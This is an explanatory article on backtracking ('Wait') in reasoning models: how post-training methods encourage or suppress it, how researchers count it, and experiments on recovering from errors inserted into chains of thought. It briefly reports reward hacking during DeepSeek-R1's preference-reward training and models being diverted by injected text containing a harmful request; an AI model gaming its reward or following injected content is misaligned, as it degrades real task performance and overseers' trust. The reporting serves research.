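# Backtracking in language model reasoning: how post-training teaches it, strengthens it and removes it

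## Reasoning models, post-training and backtracking

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made such models well known in 2024 and 2025. Researchers call the written working a *chain of thought*, or a reasoning trace. Unlike a polished solution, it often includes *backtracking*, where the model writes something like "Wait", goes back to an earlier step, and corrects it or tries another route. Developers can teach, strengthen or remove backtracking, depending on the method they use, during *post-training*, which is all the training that follows a model's first long pass over text.

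The number puzzle Countdown shows the behaviour in a small space. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, and in the version here each number must appear exactly once. An invented trace might run like this:

> The numbers are 2, 7, 9 and 25, and the target is 75. I'll start with something large. 25 × 2 = 50, which leaves 25 to make from 7 and 9. 7 + 9 = 16, and 50 + 16 = 66, which is too low. 7 × 9 = 63, and 50 + 63 = 113, which is too high. Wait, maybe doubling the 25 straight away is the problem. I'll add the 9 first. 25 + 9 = 34, then 34 × 2 = 68, and 68 + 7 = 75. 25, 9, 2 and 7 each appear once, so the answer is (25 + 9) × 2 + 7.

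The backtracking begins at "Wait", where the model drops the product 25 × 2 and starts again from 25 + 9. The remark "66, too low" is *verification*, because it compares a result with the puzzle's target. The closing check that all four numbers appear once is also verification, though it finds no error and changes nothing. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, defining backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after an error is found, and verification as systematically checking intermediate results. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on a reasoning model of that name, add that a step is backtracking only if it reverses course, so going on to the next computation does not qualify.

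Backtracking is *self-correction* only when it replaces a real error with something right. It does so here because once the model had doubled the 25, no combination of 50, 7 and 9 could make 75, and it had to go back. Suppose instead that the model had already reached 75, then written "Wait, maybe the 7 should go in before the doubling", worked out (25 + 7) × 2 + 9 = 73, and returned to its first answer. That would be *unnecessary backtracking*, since nothing before it was wrong. A reader can't distinguish the two cases from the word "Wait" alone.

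A model can also backtrack without using a particular word to signal it. When Gandhi and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, it at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one candidate after another without comment until one worked.

The model in the trace revised its work without outside feedback, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) call *intrinsic* correction in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. An *extrinsic* correction starts from a separate verifier, a tool, or a prompt telling the model to reconsider.

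### Tokens, base models and chains of thought

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining runs the model over a vast body of text and, at each position, raises the probability of the token that came next.

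Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text more readily than it answers questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics problems with no added text around the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, was the least likely to answer. It and the Llama model answered more often when the researchers put the question in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

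Writing out the working helps because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. Each written step adds computation before the answer, and later steps can build on earlier ones. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π, which looks complicated but equals 1. GPT-4o and Claude, strong models at the time, never got it right when they had to answer directly. Instructions to think step by step help a lot on such questions because the model can then factor, cancel and simplify in writing.

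An ordinary chain of thought still runs straight from question to answer, as a textbook solution does. Xiang and colleagues see a gap in the training data, because textbooks print finished proofs and omit failed attempts. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600-odd contestants found it. Most tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which don't work. The solution is easy to find online, but hardly anyone discusses why the convex hull approach fails. A model pretrained on such text sees many finished solutions and few examples of somebody abandoning an approach, though those few matter for the history below.

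### The usual order of post-training

In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) divides post-training into three types. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form. Preference tuning teaches taste, using a learned judge to score outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment, using a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check to score them.

Post-training often applies supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a reasoning model trained this way, with direct preference optimization as the second stage and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the third. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), three earlier stages produce the family's base model: pretraining, mid-training (a shorter run on selected data)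 and an extension to longer texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the preference stage of the 7-billion-parameter model used about 200,000 pairs of answers and the reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts.

Many recipes skip stages. The Olmo 3 family itself includes "RL-Zero" models, which go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 developers also found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after the preference stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning, although much of the theory about preference data and reasoning suggests the opposite.

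### What each training signal moves

All of these methods work by making some tokens more probable and others less. The useful question for each is how it would change the probability of the "Wait" in the Countdown trace.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on questions paired with example answers. It raises the probability of every token in each answer, given the tokens before it, without scoring the answer as a whole. SFT on the Countdown trace would make the model more likely to write "Wait" after a run of failed sums, but also more likely to open with the bad move, 25 × 2.

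*Distillation* of reasoning models is SFT on traces that another, usually stronger, model wrote. Training raises the probability of the tokens in those traces, so the smaller model learns the larger one's habits along with its solutions. Developers do any scoring before training, when they filter the traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes open projects that used from about 10,000 to more than a million examples, with filters such as exact-match checks and unit tests.

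*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs questions and a way to check answers, but no written solutions. The model makes several complete attempts at each question, known as *rollouts*, and a program checks the result of each. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in successful rollouts and lowers it for those in failed ones. GRPO, a common method, scores each rollout relative to the others for the same question. "Wait" tends to become more likely if rollouts that contain it reach the correct answer, 75, more often than rollouts that do not. The checks can go beyond arithmetic; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists test pass rates, proof validity and simulator scores.

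*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from *preference data*, in which labellers mark which of two answers is better but not by how much. Developers train a *reward model* on these labels to score each answer. They then sample new answers from the language model, raise the probability of the tokens in those that score well, and lower it for the rest. If labellers dislike rambling, this training can make the model less likely to write "Wait", even when its final answer is right.

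*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer's tokens relative to those of the rejected answer, measured against a frozen copy of the model. If the preferred answer goes straight to (25 + 9) × 2 + 7 and the rejected one is the trace with the dead end, training makes "Wait" less likely.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the goals of RLHF and RLVR in a single notation, which makes the difference easy to see. Slightly shortened, the two look like this:

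| RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|
| $\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi_{\theta}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$ | $\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ (z,y) \sim \pi_{\theta}}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^{*})\big]$ |

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π_θ is the language model with weights θ. 𝔼 is an average over prompts and sampled answers, and training adjusts θ to make this average as large as possible. In RLHF, r(x, y) is the reward model's score. RLVR replaces this score with a check that equals 1 if y matches the known answer y* and 0 otherwise. Under RLVR, models usually write a reasoning trace, z, before the answer.

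The RLVR reward does not depend on the trace z. A trace with five dead ends that arrives at y* gets the same reward as a clean derivation, unless a developer adds a penalty for detours. A reward model scores whatever text developers give it, which may or may not include the reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues built a hybrid in which the model writes a trace and the reward model scores only the final response. So whether the feedback comes from preferences or from a check does not determine whether the reasoning is scored.

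Both formulas omit a term that RLHF usually includes, a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model (the KL penalty). A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model's output close to such text. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based check doesn't have this limitation, so developers of reasoning models can drop the penalty, as the Olmo 3 developers did.

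### The "aha moment"

Backtracking became widely known in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped SFT because, they argued, human-written solutions often omit explicit reflection and verification, and a model that imitates them may explore less. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and on its format. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses became much longer.

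At an intermediate stage, the developers found a response to an equation with nested square roots in which the model did some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started over from the original equation. In this well-known example, the algebra printed before the "Wait" is correct, and after restarting, the model repeats the same first step of squaring both sides. The paper omits the lines between the printed algebra and the "Wait", so readers cannot tell whether the model had made an error.

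The word counts are firmer evidence that something changed. Ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" was rare early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The developers also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, so some of the late rise may be due to the higher limit.

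R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers brought SFT back for DeepSeek-R1. They started with SFT on a few thousand examples, followed by reinforcement learning, more SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning. That last round combined rule-based checks with reward models. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, not the reasoning, and the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. They found that using these rewards for more steps could lead to *reward hacking*, where the score rises while the model gets worse at the actual task. They also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models using 800,000 examples.

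Later work disputes both that reinforcement learning created backtracking and that backtracking does much good. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning, and the DeepSeek developers had acknowledged that the model's pretraining text contained a significant volume of reasoning traces. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" in open models mostly to their training data. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that changes of course in small models seldom improved accuracy.

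### A habit that is usually unnecessary

DeepSeek-R1 also backtracks far more than it needs to. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, had another language model classify R1's backtracking on mathematics and logic problems, and the vast majority of it served no purpose. They do not take this as a sign that training went wrong, because checking one's own work is hard and a model cannot reliably backtrack only where it has made a mistake. Training can instead set how cautious the model is in general. Zhao and colleagues call backtracking a *robust strategy*, meaning a way of answering that is slightly worse on most questions but prevents large losses on some. In Countdown, backtracking adds a few dozen tokens on puzzles where the first route would have worked, but it lets the model solve puzzles like the one above, where the first route could never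 have reached 75.

Backtracking is usually unnecessary but sometimes decisive, and training signals differ in whether they encourage it. A program that checks answers gives full credit for a puzzle solved by backtracking and deducts nothing for the extra words. A person comparing two correct answers may well prefer the shorter one. When Zhao and colleagues used a language model to stand in for such a person, it chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. SFT trains a model to reproduce whatever mix of useful and useless backtracking its examples contain.

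## How backtracking is counted and how often it changes the answer

The easiest way to measure backtracking is to count words such as "wait" and "hmm". *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses an unusually long list, with phrases for taking something back ("oops", "scratch that", "I was wrong"), revising ("instead", "let me redo") and branching off ("alternatively", "on the other hand"). The researchers fixed the list before running their experiments, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. They call the count a surface measure, have not yet checked it against hand labels, and use it only to compare conditions.

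Researchers can also use a language model to label every step of a trace. For *Apriel-Reasoner*, the developers used GPT-5.4 to split each trace into steps and sort the steps into eight types. Verification and backtracking are separate types, so a failed check and the change of course after it are often two consecutive steps. The developers call a step *non-productive* if it only repeats what the trace has already established.

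A third method compares the answers in a trace, regardless of wording. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every line that proposes an answer to the question, right or wrong. They call these lines *candidate answers*, and the text between one candidate and the next a *reflection*. They then checked whether the answer changed after each reflection.

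The table applies all three methods to an invented trace in which a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47.

| Line of the trace | Word list | Step label | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12... | none | forward reasoning | none |
| 2. This list is getting too long to finish. I'll count the multiples of each number. | none | backtracking | none |
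| 3. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, which makes 53. | none | forward reasoning | 53 |
| 4. Wait, 53 counts the multiples of 15 twice. There are 6 of them, so it's 47. | "wait" | backtracking | 47 |
| 5. Actually, are there 6? 15 × 6 = 90 and 15 × 7 = 105, so yes. | "actually" | verification | none |
| 6. Hmm, okay, 47. | "hmm" | non-productive | 47 |

The word list gives three backtracks, the step labels give two, and the candidate answer changes once. Only line 4 counts under all three methods. Line 2 is a real change of approach, but only the step labels count it, because it contains no word from the list and comes before any candidate answer. Lines 5 and 6 contain words from the list but change neither the approach nor the answer.

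Even the label on line 5 is debatable, because the 6 had already appeared on line 4. Under the *Apriel-Reasoner* instructions, the labeller should mark a step as repetition if its conclusion has already appeared, even when the step looks like verification. A successful check can therefore be counted as a non-productive step.

Real traces also contain backtracking without cue words. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested detectors built from a model's internal activity on reasoning passages with words such as "wait" removed. A detector applied to whole chunks of text still flagged 66% of the backtracking passages, while detectors applied token by token flagged under 5%.

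### How common backtracking is

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, used automatic labels and found backtracking in 3–10% of reasoning chunks. *Apriel-Reasoner* reports figures in the same range on AIME 2025, where backtracking made up 5.6% of steps before reinforcement learning and 6.4% after it. Verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of steps, and non-productive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2%.

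Even if only a few percent of steps are backtracks, a long trace can contain many of them. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems. The median trace had 330 lines on the 2024 problems and 405 on the 2025 ones. They used the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, to score each line for backtracking, and they treat the score as a measure of severity. At the lowest threshold, nearly every trace contains a backtrack. At a threshold of 50 or 60, which excludes minor rechecks, 77–84% of correct traces and about 98% of wrong ones still contain one.

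D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, by contrast, found a change of course in only 6.31% of their samples, which were whole traces from smaller models. A rate of about 6% can therefore mean that models change course several times in nearly every answer or not at all in most answers, depending on what is counted.

Backtracks were also highly autocorrelated in the ICLR workshop study, meaning that chunks with backtracking tended to be next to each other. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into bursts. With a moderate threshold, correct AIME 2024 traces averaged just under two bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces nearly five. Correct traces had their first backtrack at around 2,000 words, and wrong traces at around 3,000. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4–5% of lines in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21–25% in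 wrong ones.

Other researchers have found the same association with cruder measures. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted keywords and found fewer backtracks in correct traces than in incorrect ones for every model and benchmark it covered, though each backtrack in the correct traces was usually longer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report 2.57% accuracy in traces with a change of course and 16.44% in those without. These results don't show that backtracking causes wrong answers, because hard problems produce more errors and more backtracking, and a model is more likely to try another approach when its current one isn't working.

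The ICLR workshop study also tested predictors of backtracking. Those that used surface features of the text reached an ROC-AUC of up to 0.80. ROC-AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a random chunk with backtracking higher than a random chunk without it, and guessing would give 0.50. *Linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, were better at recognising backtracking under way and at predicting it one step ahead. With false alarms on 5% of chunks without backtracking, the probes caught at most 47% of the backtracking.

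That is decent evidence that the model's internal state differs around a backtrack, but the signal would be unreliable for flagging backtracking. If 5% of chunks contain backtracking, it would flag about 24 chunks correctly and 48 incorrectly out of every thousand.

### How often reflection rescues a wrong answer

Kang and colleagues applied their method to eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. The other four, including Qwen3-8B, were trained by distillation. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500, which is the easiest.

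To find the candidate answers, the researchers gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, the question and the numbered lines of the reasoning. It recorded each line that stated an answer or left only a trivial last step, such as taking a remainder. A rule-based program then checked which candidates were right. Human annotators reviewed 426 extracted candidates from 100 rollouts and accepted 94%.

Kang and colleagues call a reflection *confirmatory* if it leaves the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and *corrective* if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The remaining reflections change one wrong answer to another or a right answer to a wrong one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases less than 2% were corrective. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of R1's backtracking is unnecessary.

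These percentages understate how useful reflection is. The extractor was instructed to record every statement of an answer, including plain repetition, so "Hmm, okay, 47" in the table above counts as a confirmatory reflection. Models often repeat their answers. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports about eight answer proposals per rollout, even though about 87% of rollouts contained only one distinct answer. A rollout that corrected its answer once and then restated it nine times would score as 10% corrective. The percentage is also lower when the first candidate is right, because there is nothing to correct.

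The change in accuracy is a better guide. The models spent between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, which raised their average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain varied a good deal between datasets. The averages below are for the eight models together, calculated from Kang and colleagues' figures for each one.

| Dataset | Candidates per rollout | Average gain after first candidate (points) | Lowest and highest gain |
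|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 0.6 | −1.2 to 2.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| AMC | 4.6 | 0.6 | −2.1 to 2.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 to 8.6 |
| Math500 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 to 5.6 |

The largest gain was on Olympiad Bench, where Magistral-Small went from 68.9% to 77.5%. On Math500, Qwen3-8B gained only 5.2 points, from 92.2% to 97.4%, but its error rate fell by two thirds between the first candidate and the final answer. A robust strategy would produce this kind of result. The true gains may be smaller, because annotators rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates. If the extractor picks out an intermediate number as the first answer, the real answer that follows looks like a correction.

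Kang and colleagues report that models reflect more on easier problems, as measured by the number of candidate answers they propose, and conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Two of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from R1, do the opposite, proposing fewer answers on the easier Math500 than on either AIME set.

The pattern also reverses if one counts tokens. All eight models wrote more after the first candidate answer on AIME 2024 than on Math500; for Qwen3-8B the averages were 3,676 and 2,345 tokens. Easy problems have more restatements, which take up a larger share of a short trace. On hard problems most of the work comes before the first candidate, and the method doesn't count backtracking there as reflection.

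The researchers also tested removing the reflections by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which a small model detected. This reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added for that model. They then trained another small model to determine from the question alone whether the reasoning should continue to a third candidate. With this addition, the token saving was 24.5% and the accuracy loss was 2.9 points.

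### Training on more or fewer reflections

Models trained on long, reflective traces still tend to do better than models trained on short ones. To find out why, Kang and colleagues built six training sets that differed in the number of reflections. They started with rollouts that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each rollout at its first candidate answer, then at its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the model that wrote the rollout finish each shortened version with a final answer.

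Each of the six sets had 28 million tokens. Traces cut at a later candidate are longer, so the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions and the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

Models trained on data with more reflection did better, even though that data contained fewer questions. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points. The trained models also wrote an extra 5,636 tokens of reflection per rollout, which added only 0.3 points. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for a larger share of the gain, with 1.15 points compared with 2.65 from first candidates.

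Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces show a model several routes through the same problem, which improves its first attempt, but they did not test this explanation directly. The experiment also provides little evidence about backtracking before an answer, because all six sets kept the reasoning up to the first candidate answer intact.

A second experiment tested whether models learn to correct wrong answers from examples of successful correction. The researchers found about 6,000 problems for which they had both a rollout that fixed a wrong answer and a rollout that only confirmed a right one. They mixed the two in different proportions, from no corrective rollouts to only corrective rollouts. Accuracy differed by no more than 1.7 points between the best and worst mixtures for either model. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for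 Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, and did not rise with the share of corrective rollouts.

Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern in the two models compared before and after it. First candidate answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

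### Which sentences change the outcome

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their experiments, sentences that plan or backtrack influenced the final answer more than sentences that calculate did.

The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It analysed one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. The "uncertainty management" category includes both backtracking and expressions of confusion, while "self checking" is a separate category.

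An obvious way to measure a sentence's influence is to stop the model just after it and demand an answer. Calculations come out on top in that test. But it is unfair to a sentence that sets up a useful calculation, because the model has to answer before doing the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model carry on:

1. They cut the trace just before a sentence S and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each time, it wrote some new sentence T in place of S.
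2. They did the same with S left in, again 100 times.
3. They dropped the runs from step 1 in which T meant much the same as S, judging by a standard measure of similarity between sentences.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

In symbols, the importance of S is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

where A′ is the final answer when T replaces S, and A is the final answer when S stays. The *KL divergence*, D_KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. A sentence scores high if the model would have ended up with different answers after saying something else at that point. By this measure planning and uncertainty management scored highest, and self-checking scored low.

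One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer steadily fell. In sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal, and the share jumped. It got 419,430 and from that the correct answer, 19. It then flagged the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecked both parts of the calculation, and attributed the difference to the leading zero in 0110. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 would not have revealed that sentence's importance, since the model had not yet converted anything.

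This measure registers any shift in the answers, so a backtrack that ruined a correct solution would score as high as one that corrected a wrong one. Bogdan and colleagues note that they did not formally examine error correction. Ten problems is also a small sample, although a Llama model distilled from R1 gave similar results on the same ten.

The paper's other methods rely on the model's attention. One of them blocks attention to a sentence and measures the effect on later sentences. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which maps how the steps of a trace relate to each other, found that the resulting scores predicted the links between steps no better than choosing the nearest steps. This criticism does not apply to the resampling results, which do not depend on attention.

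### Why both findings can hold

"First Try Matters" (Kang and colleagues) and "Thought Anchors" (Bogdan and colleagues) mostly cover different parts of the trace. "First Try Matters" counts only what comes after the first candidate answer. "Thought Anchors" leaves out everything after the model has settled, meaning the point from which more than 98% of continuations give the same answer. Most of the repetition and rechecking that "First Try Matters" counts would fall in the part that "Thought Anchors" leaves out. Where the two studies overlap, both found that self-checking sentences had little influence on the outcome.

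How often backtracking changes the answer also depends on the choice of problems. Bogdan and colleagues picked questions that the model was about as likely to get wrong as right, so a single sentence could change the result. On Math500, six of the eight models that Kang and colleagues tested got more than 90% of their first candidate answers right, and later sentences could not improve on those answers.

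The base-16 trace is consistent with both findings. The model first proposed 20, which was wrong, but switching to decimal conversion led it to correct its answer to 19. It then spent about twenty sentences confirming 19, which Kang and colleagues would count as confirmatory reflections that brought no gain.

Neither study measures how often backtracking fixes a mistake before the model has proposed any answer. Lee and colleagues come closer, having labelled 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation. Most of the labelling was automatic, and it followed a smaller set on which pairs of human annotators had agreed closely. Reasoning models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and their final answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step in the middle of its reasoning, the new version was sound in 84% of cases and fed into a correct final answer in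 20%, compared with 64% and 5% for the original step.

The 64% figure implies that most of the steps the models overturned were sound. Some of those corrections were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. The language model that judged the steps saw only the earlier steps each one relied on, so it could have accepted a step that followed correctly from a wrong premise.

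## Whether models recover from errors placed in their reasoning

Researchers can insert a wrong step or some irrelevant text into a partial chain of thought, so that they know it needs correcting, and let the model continue. They then measure how often the final answer is still right and how many extra tokens the model writes. Unlike a count of "Wait", this test also detects when a model should have backtracked but didn't. Researchers can also run the same problem with and without the error to separate the effect of the error from that of the problem's difficulty. Zhao and colleagues ran tests of this kind by inserting words such as "not" or "meow". Developers can also train models to continue from flawed reasoning.

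In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to school arithmetic problems and sometimes changed the result of a calculation. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of them away. The altered solution had 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered solution gave Carmen $89 when she should have had $33. Gemini 3 Flash called the figure a typo and corrected it, while Mistral Large recalculated the amount without saying which figure was wrong.

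When Mistral Large corrects an error without identifying it in the text, this still counts as a recovery if only final accuracy is measured. Similarly, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give a correct final answer after an error is inserted, even though their written reasoning remains wrong.

The altered calculations reduced accuracy by 25 to 58 percentage points in five small models and by at most 8 points in the other eight. But the partial solutions came from the dataset, so these results don't show how models respond to mistakes in their own reasoning.

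### Changing one step of a model's own trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered correct traces that nine open reasoning models had written. They kept only problems that every model had solved, which left 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each trace at roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue the trace eight times.

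The table shows how each change affected the length of the reasoning, not counting the inserted text. The figures are medians across the nine models, calculated from the researchers' results for each model.

| Change | Purpose | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | harmless | +6% |
| Paraphrase of the whole trace so far | harmless | −37% |
| Random characters scattered through the last step | noise | +18% |
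| Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step | noise | +158% |
| Wrong reasoning step | misleading | +16% |
| Made-up mathematical fact | misleading | +20% |
| Opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic | misleading | +35% |

Medians are safer here than means because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced traces about five times as long even after a correct step. With that model included, a wrong step lengthens traces by 58% on average, instead of 16%.

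Most models recovered from nearly all the changes made to their reasoning. A problem counted as a success if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. When the change came 30% of the way through the trace, the success rate was 65.3% for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 94.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's altered traces, while the smallest model succeeded on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depended mainly on which model continued the trace. Early changes did more damage than later ones.

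These rates are probably higher than they would be on difficult problems. Even the smallest model had solved every problem in the set, so a larger one could often work out the answer from scratch.

The researchers also used a language model to look for doubt about the preceding reasoning in the 20 sentences after each change. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed such doubt. The share jumped after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a made-up fact, for example, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step written by another model and then accepted the step, so some of the doubt was unnecessary.

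Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the traces' content but removed much of their hedging, and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7% before the cut and 8% after it. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the misleading ones.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover. Their paraphrasing results are weak evidence for this because paraphrasing changed everything up to the cut, while the other changes affected a single step. They tested the idea more directly on the logic problems by appending "Wait" after each change. At the 10% mark, this raised the success rate by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening, 3.0 points after a paraphrase, and about 1 point after a wrong step or a made-up fact. "Wait" therefore helped models return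 to the question, but most models already recovered from actual errors without it.

### Starting from someone else's reasoning

An earlier study, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), had much less encouraging results. It tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with four kinds of unhelpful text: rambling without content, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

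The researchers first showed the models each text and asked about its faults. The larger models recognised reasoning about an unrelated question almost perfectly, but all the models had trouble recognising wrong solutions. They then put the same texts at the start of the models' own reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of text, by up to 92% of its original level.

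Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. When the inserted text was the first tenth of reasoning about an unrelated question, the smallest model (7 billion parameters) scored 1.3 times as high as the largest (70 billion). Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Larger models were also more easily diverted when the inserted text contained a harmful request.

The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures on this test. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the unrelated text. It had at least one "aha moment" in 29 of the 30, but used it to recheck its work within that line of reasoning. Counting "Wait" in these traces would have shown a lot of backtracking, but none of it brought the model back to the real question.

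Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Adding it after the other texts raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points. A written instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also found that older models detected and corrected their own errors at different rates. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

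### Position, length and choice of problems

The two studies of reasoning models tested several of the same R1-distilled models, so differences between models can't explain most of the difference in their results. The amount of inserted text is a more likely reason. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step, while Yang and colleagues inserted between a tenth of a trace and a complete one. A complete trace may end with a final answer, and in that case the model can only recover by reopening a problem that looks finished.

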